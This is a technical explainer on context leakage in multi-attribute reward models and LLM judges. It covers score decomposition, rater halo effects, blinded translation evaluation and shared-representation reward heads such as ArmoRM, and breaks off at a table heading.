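# Context Leakage in Multi-Attribute Reward Models and LLM Judges

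## Attributes, context and what counts as leakage

Context leakage is a fault in the automatic scoring of AI outputs, in which a score that should depend only on the output changes because the prompt or source document has changed. Developers use automatic scores to compare models, pick the best of several outputs and train new models, and they often want a separate score for each attribute they care about.

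Suppose a text-to-video model makes a short clip from the prompt "a brown dog runs along a beach". An evaluator scores it out of 5 on visual quality (whether the frames are sharp, detailed and pleasing), motion quality (whether the movement is smooth and physically plausible) and text alignment (whether the clip shows what the prompt describes). If the evaluator then scores the same clip with the prompt "a chef slices onions in a busy kitchen", text alignment should fall sharply, but the other two scores should not change because they don't depend on the prompt. A drop in visual quality, say from 4.2 to 3.6, would be context leakage.

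Context here means whatever the evaluator judges the output against, such as a prompt, a source document or the conversation so far. Visual quality is a context-independent attribute because its definition concerns only the output. Text alignment is context-dependent because nobody can judge it without the prompt.

Summaries of news articles show the same split. SummEval, a standard benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries, has human ratings for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Fluency is whether the individual sentences are well formed, which a reader can judge without seeing the article. Relevance is whether the summary keeps the important content, so a reader without the article could only guess at it. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, therefore gave their automatic judges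 the article for every criterion except fluency. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, also hold that fluency "should be independent of the article text", although including the article did affect the fluency ratings in their experiment.

Whoever defines an attribute decides whether it depends on context, and the right choice is not always obvious. The annotator guidelines in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) list clarity, detail, aesthetics, safety and whether the image is reasonable under visual quality, with no mention of the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for grainy 1970s home-movie footage. An annotator who marks the grain down is following the guidelines, and one who forgives it because the prompt asked for it is letting context affect the score. A developer could reasonably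 prefer a definition under which requested grain is not a flaw. Visual quality would then be context-dependent, and the same change in the score would be correct. Whether a change in score counts as leakage therefore depends on how the attribute was defined.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model takes a context x and an output y and returns a number. It is trained on human or AI judgments to give better outputs higher numbers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common construction, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into an internal vector, and a small final layer, often a single linear one, turns that vector into a score. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards outputs that a reward model scores highly. A multi-attribute reward model returns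 several numbers, typically using a separate final layer, or head, for each attribute.

Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences. An annotator looks at two outputs for the same context and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula links that choice to the scores r:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

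Here y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change any predicted probability. Pairwise training therefore doesn't determine the general level of the scores for each prompt.

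The alternative is to train on numerical ratings, by minimizing the squared difference between the model's score and the annotator's. The level of the score does matter in that case. Liu and colleagues could compare the two methods directly because the same annotators had supplied both kinds of label. Their data consist of 182,000 triplets, each a prompt with two videos, from 12 video models. Annotators recorded a win, a loss or a tie for each attribute, and also rated each video from 1 to 5. The pairwise model was more accurate at every training set size. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because annotators can often still pick a winner between two videos they rated equally.

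To train or select with several attributes, a developer usually needs one number, and the standard way to get it is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

where s_k is the score on attribute k and w_k its weight. Liu and colleagues give each of their three attributes a weight of one third when they fine-tune a video model. In another experiment they steer generation with weights of their choosing, and the choice matters a great deal. With all the weight on text alignment, the steered videos beat the original model's on that attribute 70% of the time, by the reward model's own scores. With the weight split between visual and motion quality, the figure fell to 27%. Leaving the weights unstated is no way out either. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, point out that even exact scores on every criterion leave the winner open until somebody specifies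 how conflicting criteria trade off. Six judges that they tested nonetheless picked winners that nothing in the instructions supported, in 9% to 81% of such conflicts.

Those judges were LLM judges, which are large language models that receive written criteria and an output in their prompt and return a rating. An LLM judge needs no preference data for the task, and a developer can change an attribute by rewriting a sentence. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, separates scalar from generative ones, and LLM judges belong to the generative kind. Both kinds can derive a numerical score from an internal vector. Haldar and colleagues, for instance, take the probabilities that the judge's model assigns to the five tokens "1" to "5", compute the expected rating and round it. LLM judges add a choice about how to group criteria into calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric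 Judges* (2026) distinguishes per-criterion judging, with one call for each criterion, from whole-rubric judging, where a single call returns a verdict on every criterion.

### Splitting a score into three parts

An attribute score is context-independent if, for every output y,

$$s_k(x,y) = s_k(x',y) \quad \text{for all contexts } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Mao and colleagues use the same condition to define what they call the prompt-free part of a reward, but they are concerned with too little dependence on the prompt. They study a single overall reward, which should depend on the prompt, and found reward models whose preferences between two responses hardly changed when they swapped in unrelated prompts. A visual-quality score, by contrast, should be this stable.

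LLM judges can return different ratings for identical inputs, so for them s_k must denote the average rating over repeated calls. Otherwise, ordinary noise would be mistaken for leakage. Context independence also does not guarantee that a score is correct, since a model that gives every video a 3 satisfies the condition.

When the condition fails, it helps to know how. Any attribute score can be written as

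$$s_k(x,y) = q_k(y) + b_k(x) + c_k(x,y)$$

with three conditions that make the split unique: b_k averages to zero over contexts; c_k averages to zero over contexts for each output; and c_k averages to zero over outputs for each context. The first term, q_k(y), is the output's own score, averaged over all the contexts. The second, b_k(x), is offset leakage: the amount by which a context raises or lowers every output alike. The third, c_k(x,y), is interaction leakage, the amount by which a context favours some outputs over others. Context independence holds when b_k and c_k are both zero everywhere.

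A second clip, of a chef, makes the terms concrete. Suppose the visual-quality scores come out like this:

| | Dog prompt | Chef prompt | Average, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog clip | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Chef clip | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The dog prompt averages 3.95 and the chef prompt 3.75, against 3.85 overall, so b is +0.1 for the dog prompt and −0.1 for the chef prompt. The remainder, c, is +0.2 for each clip with its own prompt and −0.2 with the other's. The clips score nearly the same on average, yet the dog clip wins by 0.5 under the dog prompt and loses by 0.3 under the chef prompt. The reversal comes entirely from c, because b cancels when two outputs share a context. Offset leakage, b, causes errors when somebody compares scores across prompts or applies a fixed pass mark. Pairwise training cannot correct it because, as noted above, the Bradley-Terry formula does not include b.

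The table must pair every video with every prompt. Ordinary data contain only the diagonal, where each video is paired with the prompt that produced it, so we can't use them to separate the quality of a video from the effect of a favourable prompt.

Statisticians who study human raters have long made this kind of split. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to LLM ratings of language learners' writing, treating different wordings of the scoring instructions as the contexts. One component is the signal from the responses themselves. Other components measure how much a wording makes all the scores harsher or milder, and how much it reorders the responses. Only the reordering counts as error for rankings, while the shifts in severity also count for absolute scores. In Kishore's simulated data, a single rating has a reliability of 0.74 for rankings and 0.67 for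 absolute scores. The simulation also has a built-in bias towards longer responses, which none of the reliability checks detected because it is part of the signal component. Similarly, q_k can include a preference for length or saturated colours that holds under every prompt, which is a bias but not leakage.

Mao and colleagues warn against averaging a reward over prompts to get its prompt-free part. In their example, one response leads another by a million points on one prompt in a thousand and trails by one point on the rest. The first response averages about 1,000 and the second 0.999, even though the second is better on almost every prompt. They attribute this to the arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores, but a shift in level cancels when both responses are scored on the same prompts. The problem comes from the one enormous gap. Ratings from 1 to 5 leave little room for such a gap,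 but a pairwise reward model's scores are unbounded, so for those models it is worth checking the individual gaps as well as the mean.

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the offset can get. The study held a set of images fixed and changed only a line of text in the instructions to a vision-language model that rates image quality from 1 to 5. Telling the model that the image came from a good source instead of a bad one raised the average rating by 0.235 points, and quoting an unverified earlier rating of 4.50 instead of 1.50 raised it by 0.820. After the model was trained on images where the added line usually matched the true quality, both shifts grew to about 1.36, and even repeating a neutral sentence eight times instead of once shifted the average rating by 0.587 points. When the lines were shuffled across the training images, so that the text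 no longer predicted quality, all the shifts fell below 0.01. Each figure is an average over images, so any interaction averages out and the figure measures a difference in b. The added lines were hints about quality rather than prompts that the image had to match, so this effect is closely related to context leakage but not identical to it. Still, it suggests that a model's sensitivity to the accompanying text depends heavily on whether that text predicted the labels in training.

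### Leakage, halo and legitimate correlation

Even accurate scores for visual quality and text alignment would correlate across videos, because a weak video model tends both to produce blurry frames and to miss much of what the prompt asked for. Halo is any correlation beyond that. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay scoring, Sunkavalli (2026) defines it as correlation among a rater's sub-scores that the true structure of ability does not explain. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody observes the true structure directly.

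A claim of context leakage, by contrast, is about how one score on one output changes when the context changes. It doesn't depend on correlations between attributes or on an estimate of true quality.

The two faults meet when one of the attributes in the halo depends on the context. Say that an evaluator's visual-quality score is the clip's real visual quality plus a fifth of its text alignment:

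$$s_{\text{visual}}(x,y) = v(y) + 0.2\, t(x,y)$$

If a change of prompt lowers text alignment t from 4 to 1, visual quality falls by 0.6, from 4.2 to 3.6, as in the first example. The halo has made a context-independent score depend on the prompt. Most of the effect will usually be interaction leakage, because alignment depends on how well a particular clip fits a particular prompt, but prompts that are easy to satisfy also add an offset. When each attribute has a nominal weight of one third, the halo also raises the effective weight of text alignment in the weighted sum to 0.4.

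Halo and leakage can also occur separately. When smooth motion inflates the visual-quality score, the fault is halo without leakage, because both attributes belong to the clip and changing the prompt won't reveal it. If the words "award-winning cinematography" in a prompt raise the visual-quality score of any clip, that is leakage, even if text alignment plays no part. Two other instabilities resemble leakage. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses criterion interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same call while the prompt and output stay fixed. *RewardVerse* (2026) uses "context shift" for video scores that vary when instructions are paraphrased or inputs are reordered. Those changes alter how the question is asked but not what the video is judged against.

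Leakage can enter a score at three places. Human annotators often see the prompt while they rate visual quality, as Liu and colleagues' annotators did, so a poor match with the prompt may lower the visual-quality label. A reward model that computes every attribute from one internal vector, built from both prompt and output, lets the prompt influence all the scores. Liu and colleagues call this mechanism context leakage. An LLM judge that writes several scores in one call has the earlier scores in its input when it produces the later ones, so a low mark for text alignment can lower the visual-quality mark that follows it.

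## Halo in the human ratings that reward models learn from

Human labels are the earliest of these entry points, and errors in them can pass to every model trained on them. People who rate one thing on several attributes tend to give ratings that agree too closely. Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, traces this observation to a 1907 study by Wells, in which ratings of American authors' separate literary qualities shifted towards the rater's view of each author's general merit.

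The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the same pattern in 1920 in ratings of military men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of the figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an army scale, and the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67, on average, with flying ability. A true correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique is hard to believe, but the ratings alone don't show how much of that figure is error.

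An experiment can test for halo by keeping the rated attribute fixed and changing something else. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. They showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

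Most students who saw the warm interview found the instructor's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm role, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. Silent tapes couldn't check the accent ratings, so that result is a little less secure.

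The students didn't notice that their liking for the instructor affected their other ratings. Most of those Nisbett and Wilson asked said it had not, and some heatedly denied any effect when pressed. Students in the cold group reported the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A developer therefore can't find out by asking annotators whether prompts affect their visual-quality labels.

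Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that comes closer to context leakage. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the effect was largest when the essay was poor. In the previous section's terms, the general rise is offset leakage and the extra rise for poor essays is interaction leakage. However, a reader doesn't judge an essay against its supposed author.

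### True correlation and rater error

Most rating data come from people filling in forms, not from experiments, so the correlation between attributes is usually the only evidence available. Psychometricians divide this correlation into true halo, which comes from real overlap between the attributes, and illusory halo, which the raters add. Here, "halo" alone means illusory halo. Nobody observes true halo directly, so a 1981 review by Cooper, which Kim quotes, calls halo only "putatively inflated correlations".

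Nisbett and Wilson also point out that raters' tastes can make two ratings correlate without one judgment influencing the other. They imagine a football player who admires a hearty manner and a brawny build, and a drama student who admires wit and a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though the two students favour different people.

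Suppose that we did know the true correlation. Let visual quality v and text alignment t correlate at 0.5 across a set of clips, while the annotators' ratings of them correlate at 0.8. With both attributes measured in standard deviations, a simple model of halo adds some of each attribute to the rating of the other:

$$s_v = v + a\,t, \qquad s_t = t + b\,v$$

If the true correlation is ρ, the ratings then correlate at

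$$\frac{\rho(1+ab) + a + b}{\sqrt{(1+a^2+2a\rho)(1+b^2+2b\rho)}}$$

At ρ = 0.5, quite different kinds of halo give the same answer:

| Direction of the halo | a | b | Correlation in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment affects visual quality | 0.65 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each affects the other | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Visual quality affects alignment | 0 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

Context leakage depends only on *a*. If a new prompt lowers a clip's alignment by one standard deviation, its visual-quality rating falls by 0.65 in the first row, by 0.27 in the second and not at all in the third. So a correlation can't measure leakage, even when we know how much of the correlation is error.

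Random error also shrinks correlations, which makes halo harder to detect. If 40% of the variance in each rating is independent noise, the 0.8 becomes 0.48, and labels with substantial halo look as though they have none. Psychologists have argued over this. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) had people rate sets of videotapes whose true correlations varied widely. The correlations in the ratings hardly followed the true ones, and the raters overestimated the correlation only where the true one was small. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed those data and replied that halo combined with inaccurate rating can produce a correlation below the true one. They suspected that halo was more widespread than such studies implied.

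Fisicaro and Lance proposed three causal models of halo in 1990, which Kim summarizes. In the general impression model, a rater's overall opinion of an item affects every rating of it. In the salient dimension model, the rating of one conspicuous attribute affects the ratings of the others. In the inadequate discrimination model, raters can't tell the criteria apart, perhaps because the descriptions are vague. For video labels, these causes would call for different remedies. Clearer guidelines should help annotators who confuse visual quality with alignment, but may do little for those who are annoyed that the clip shows the wrong animal.

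In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) set up rating conditions meant to favour each of three causal models of halo. General-impression halo appeared even in the conditions designed to produce the other kinds, and they concluded that halo should be defined as the influence of a general impression. If that holds for video annotators, hiding the prompt is more likely to work than rewriting the guidelines, because a prompt they haven't seen can't contribute to their impression.

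Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, went further and challenged the whole standard account, including the assumptions that halo is common and harmful. Since nobody had managed to separate true from illusory halo, they proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. Their doubts about the harm have some support from a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer, cited by Kim, in which halo was only weakly related to rating accuracy.

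One reason follows from the model above. When each attribute affects the other equally and the two have equal weights, the sum of the ratings is (1 + a)(v + t), which ranks clips in the same order as the true sum. When the weights differ, halo can change their effective ratio. If a developer gives visual quality a weight of 0.8 and alignment 0.2, the intended ratio is 4 to 1, but with a and b both at 0.27, the ratio in practice is about 2 to 1. Halo may thus be harmless to somebody who wants one equally weighted overall ranking and still distort the separate scores, which are the reason for collecting multi-attribute labels.

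I find the critique of correlational indices convincing, but it does not apply to experiments like the one with the Belgian instructor, in which the researchers changed one variable and measured the effect on another.

### Hiding the source from the rater

In the 1960s, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which assessed machine translation in the United States, paid the Harvard psychologist John B. Carroll to develop a way of measuring translation quality. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) wanted each sentence rated for intelligibility, which was whether it read like normal, well-edited prose, and for fidelity, which was whether it kept the meaning of the original. Intelligibility is context-independent, while fidelity is context-dependent.

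The material was a Russian book on cybernetics in six English translations, three by people and three by machines. Raters judged 144 sentences over three sessions. In each session, they first rated the intelligibility of 48 translated sentences on a nine-point scale, seeing one sentence per page without the original. They then read a second set of pages, which printed a reference sentence under each translation, and rated how much the reference added to what they had already understood, so a high rating meant low fidelity. The reference was the original sentence for the 18 raters who read Russian and a careful English version for the 18 Harvard students who did not.

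This order of work kept the source text from affecting the students' intelligibility ratings. Yet across the six translations, the average ratings for intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly related, which leakage from the source can't explain. Much of the relation is presumably real, because a garbled sentence conveys less of the original's meaning. But a rater who remembered struggling with a sentence may also have marked down its fidelity. Blinding blocks only the halo from fidelity to intelligibility, which is the kind that produces context leakage.

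The near-perfect relation also rests on only six averages, and individual sentences did not always follow it. ALPAC's printed version of the experiment (1966) mentions "a few particular sentences" for which the two ratings gave different information, whereas Carroll's journal article says there were numerous ones. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation had "each machine is far from being called an automaton", and the students gave it 8.33 for intelligibility. Because the translation had changed the meaning, they then gave the reference sentence 5.67 for added information, which is high for such a readable translation. Hiding the source matters most for fluent but inaccurate output like this, since a rater who already knew about the error might have rated the translation less intelligible.

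The Russian readers show how hard it can be to keep people from using context they already know. Carroll thought it unrealistic to ask them to forget their Russian, and told them to use whatever helped them understand. On average, they rated the translations slightly more intelligible than the students did, but for some sentences the gap was large. One machine translation that began "What kind of degree of automation give/let at present right/law call" got 3.67 from the students and 6.33 from the Russian readers.

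Later evaluation campaigns kept the pair of attributes under new names. The American defence research agency DARPA rated machine translations for adequacy and fluency in its 1993 tests (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993). By 2007, two five-point scales for fluency and adequacy were the traditional measure in several international campaigns (Koehn, 2007, *Evaluating Evaluation*). Denkowski (2010) recounts that in the 2007 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, annotators agreed more with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, when they ranked translations than when they judged adequacy and fluency. Ranking gives more consistent labels, but a single overall ranking does not separate the attributes. Neither better agreement nor a strong correlation can establish that the source text did not influence a fluency rating, because raters who share a bias also agree.

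### Changing the order, or the rater

If one judgment affects the next, changing their order might help. Kim tested this by having 11 newly trained Korean raters score 30 essays by Asian learners of English on seven-point scales for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. The software showed one criterion at a time beside the essay and did not let raters go back. Each rater scored all the essays three times, at intervals, with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order.

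The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order. Kim concludes that random order reduced halo slightly, and suggests that the fixed orders produced more halo because they put similar criteria next to each other, content beside organization and vocabulary beside language use. Other indices in the study also showed less halo in random order, but with 11 raters and differences this small, I wouldn't expect randomizing the order of criteria to help much.

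A comparison within the same study looks more promising. To select the essays, Kim had first asked four experienced teachers to rate them on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. The correlations between their ratings on different criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61, averaging about 0.4. Organization and vocabulary correlated at 0.23 for the experts and at 0.72 for the novices in the standard order. The experts differed from the novices in experience as well as procedure, so we can't tell from the study which made the difference. Still, the novices also saw only one criterion at a time, and their ratings evidently remained closely correlated with only a few seconds between criteria.

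Developers could go further and have different people rate each attribute. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, review work by Lai and colleagues in which this arrangement appeared to reduce halo. Using separate annotators costs more, and it fails if the same feature sways all of them. For example, if the annotators rating picture quality can see the prompt, they may all give lower scores to a clip that ignores it.

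Eckes and Jin tried to identify the raters responsible for halo with a statistical model by Jin and Chiu that sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters treat some criteria as harder to score well on than others, and halo raters treat all of them as equally hard. In simulations, the model put over 99% of raters in the right class. On real ratings of German-language exams, it classed none of the 18 raters in one dataset and three of the 12 in another as halo raters, but it fitted the data no better than a model without halo. The model is also designed to detect raters who hardly distinguish the criteria at all. An annotator who is usually stricter about alignment than about visual quality, but lets one rating slightly influence the other, could easily be classed as normal.

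### Labels for training reward models

Preference data for today's reward models often come from the conditions that Carroll avoided. For instance, Liu and colleagues' annotators could see the prompt. Defining visual quality separately does little to prevent a halo effect, since Nisbett and Wilson's students showed one even though the form had a separate line for the accent.

Splitting an overall judgment into attributes does not reliably improve human ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers containing deliberate flaws. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had them judge several dimensions separately. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not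 significantly improve the crowd workers'. The reason may be halo, or it may be that crowd workers don't check facts even when asked to rate accuracy.

Publishing the correlations between attributes, as a dataset's developers might do to show that the labels are distinct, would not settle the matter, for the reasons in the worked example. A small experiment would. The developer assigns annotators at random to two groups, who rate the visual quality of the same clips, one group with the prompt and one without. A third group rates text alignment. If the halo has the simple form used above, then

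$$s_v^{\text{prompt shown}} - s_v^{\text{prompt hidden}} = a\,t + \text{noise}$$

The clip's real visual quality cancels in the difference, which removes the true correlation that complicates the observational data. The slope of the difference against alignment estimates a. A few hundred clips might be enough, depending on how noisy the ratings are. The ratings from the group without the prompt are also the cleaner training labels.

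This work is worth doing before training because a better model won't correct the labels. In the previous section's example of halo, annotators add a fifth of text alignment to their visual quality ratings. Training on numerical ratings pushes the model towards the average label for each prompt and output, which here is v(y) + 0.2 t(x,y). Averaging over more annotators removes their random errors but leaves the 0.2 t(x,y) term, because it has the same sign for all of them. A model that fits the labels perfectly therefore reproduces the leak in full.

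Pairwise labels are no less vulnerable to halo. Suppose the first of two clips is better by 0.3 points in real visual quality, and the second is better by 2 points in alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an unbiased annotator would choose the first clip on visual quality 57% of the time. Halo turns the first clip's 0.3-point lead into a 0.1-point deficit, so the annotator chooses it only 48% of the time. The model then learns that the second clip has slightly better visual quality.

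Testing a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check, won't expose the problem either. Those labels come from the same annotators and contain the same halo, so a model that correctly ignored the prompt would be less accurate on them than one that let the prompt influence its scores.

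## How a shared representation lets context into every score

A reward model's visual-quality scores can change with the prompt even if the model was trained on labels from annotators who never saw the prompts. This can happen because the usual architecture mixes the prompt and the output before it computes any score.

### From prompt and output to a score

The model first joins the prompt x and the output y into one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments or, for video, patches of frames. Each token has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the transformer updates that vector in two ways: attention adds information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. In most of the language models that developers turn into reward models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token is therefore the only one that can draw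 on everything, and its vector after the final layer, h(x,y), serves as a summary of the prompt and output together. Each head multiplies the numbers in that vector by its own weights and adds up the results:

$$s_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here w_k is a list of weights, one for each number in h, not the single weight an attribute gets in the weighted sum. Most heads also add a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

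Current reward models vary this design, but the prompt still reaches their scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026) puts a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head on one vision-language model. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, has a separate head for each objective on a frozen language model, whose weights stay fixed while the heads train. The heads read the last 50 output tokens instead of only the final one. They don't read the prompt's tokens directly, but the prompt affects the scores because every output token has already drawn on it through attention.

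A visual-quality head gives one clip the same score under two prompts only if

$$w_k \cdot \big(h(x,y) - h(x',y)\big) = 0$$

The weights would have to cancel every change that a new prompt makes to the vector. Neither the architecture nor the training loss ensures this. The loss compares scores with labels for the training pairs, where each clip normally appears only with the prompt that produced it, so h(x′,y) never enters the calculation.

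Because the heads are linear, the earlier split of a score into q, b and c also applies to the vector h(x,y). One part of the vector depends only on the output, a second part, p(x), depends only on the prompt, and the remainder, m(x,y), depends on their combination. Head k's offset leakage is then w_k·p(x), and its interaction leakage is w_k·m(x,y). Pairwise training gives no signal about the offset, so a head's offset is a by-product of its starting weights and what it learned from the rest of the vector.

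### A worked example with two numbers

A vector of two numbers can show how a head trained on clean labels comes to depend on the prompt. Let v be a clip's real visual quality and t its text alignment, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.5 across the training clips, as in the earlier example of halo. The vector's first number, h₁, is v plus random noise with a variance of 0.5, and its second, h₂, is exactly t. The labels are exactly v, so they contain no halo.

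Least squares, the standard method for fitting numerical ratings, sets the weights to the inverse of the vector's covariance matrix times the covariance between the vector and the labels:

$$w_{\text{visual}} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The visual-quality head puts a weight of 0.2 on text alignment, even though no annotator considered alignment when rating visual quality. Since h₁ is noisy, alignment provides extra evidence about visual quality in the training data, and using it reduces the mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.30. The leaking head is also more accurate on held-out clips with their own prompts. The problem shows up only when the same clip is paired with a different prompt.

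Changing the training data changes the weights. The last column below gives the cosine between the visual-quality head's weights and the alignment head's weights, which are (0, 1). A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Training data | Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Fall in visual score when alignment drops by 1 | Cosine with alignment head |
|---|---|---|---|
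| Clean labels, own prompts | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Labels with a fifth of alignment added, own prompts | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Clean labels, prompts shuffled among the clips | 0.67, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halo in the labels doubles the existing leak and makes the two heads' weights point in more similar directions. In the formula, labels affect the weights only through their covariance with the vector, so two attributes whose labels vary with the vector in nearly the same way get nearly the same weights. If annotators gave identical ratings for two attributes, the two heads would be identical, regardless of their names. Shuffling removes the leak because alignment then carries no information about visual quality. Li and colleagues' image-quality model behaved the same way once its added text no longer predicted the labels.

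Weights at right angles would not be enough, however. Two heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give scores that correlate at 0.41 across the original clips, because h₁ and h₂ are correlated. And if the transformer computes h₁ partly from the prompt, a head that uses only h₁ also leaks context. Methods that separate the heads, which a later section covers, must address both problems.

### ArmoRM and its gate

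ArmoRM, a reward model for chatbot answers, is an early and unusually simple example of many heads sharing one vector. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze the transformer from an existing pairwise reward model based on Llama-3 8B. They computed the last token's vector for each prompt and response, then fitted a single linear layer with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, to ratings from eight datasets. With the transformer frozen, this amounts to 19 separate regressions on the same vector. No term in the loss makes the heads differ from one another or makes any head independent of the prompt. The vector also came from a model trained to predict a single overall preference, so it presumably encodes a good deal about how well a response suits its prompt.

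Wang and colleagues found most of the 19 scores highly correlated with verbosity. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$s_k' = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each λ_k was chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This treats the whole correlation as bias, although a longer answer may be more complete. The adjustment could also create leakage. Whether an answer is too long depends on the question, so the verbosity score may rightly change with the prompt. If λ_k is 0.5 and a new prompt lowers the verbosity score by 0.4, the adjusted score on attribute k rises by 0.2, even if the original score did not change.

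To combine the attributes, ArmoRM has a gate, a small network that reads the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. The gate returns 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k'(x,y)$$

The weights g_k(x) depend on the prompt because Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that could easily trigger unsafe responses and much less for prompts asking for help with mathematics.

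A gate can legitimately weight attributes differently depending on the context, but this can look like leakage to someone who checks only the final reward. Suppose one clip scores 4.5 for visual quality and 3.0 for motion, while another scores 3.5 and 4.5. For a still life of fruit, a gate might weight visual quality at 0.8 and motion at 0.2, so the first clip wins by 4.2 to 3.7. For a gymnast's floor routine, it might reverse the weights, so the second clip wins by 4.3 to 3.3. The ranking changes even though all four attribute scores stay the same. For a context-independent attribute, s_k must stay fixed when the context changes, so a test for leakage has to look at the separate scores before the gate combines them.

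ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, compared with 83.6 for the pairwise model that supplied its transformer. This is evidence that the combined reward works well, but little evidence that the head called "helpfulness" measures helpfulness, because the gate can compensate for a mislabelled head by giving it less weight or by using whatever it measures instead.

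Inspecting a reward model's weights is a poor substitute for testing what its score depends on. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) breaks the final score into the amounts that each attention and network layer contributes along the head's weights. For ArmoRM, it uses the average of the 19 weight vectors by default. Nadaf then swapped each layer's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. Across about 695 pairs per model, the layers that contributed most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most, with an average rank correlation of −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for a second reward model. This can happen because later layers can compensate for a change or amplify it. A developer who wants to know whether a score depends on the prompt should therefore change the prompt and compute the score again.

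### Moving one attribute at a time

A good test of separate heads changes one attribute of an output and records every head's score. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a newer relative of ArmoRM. They trained a Qwen3 model as an ordinary pairwise reward model and froze it. They then had two large language models rate 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and trained five linear heads to predict the average ratings. The heads' input combines vectors from six layers, taken at the token that ends the response and averaged over the response's tokens. All of these tokens come after the prompt, so their vectors can contain information from it.

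For the test, a language model rewrote each of 200 good responses five times, making one attribute worse each time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. The table shows the average drop in each head's score.

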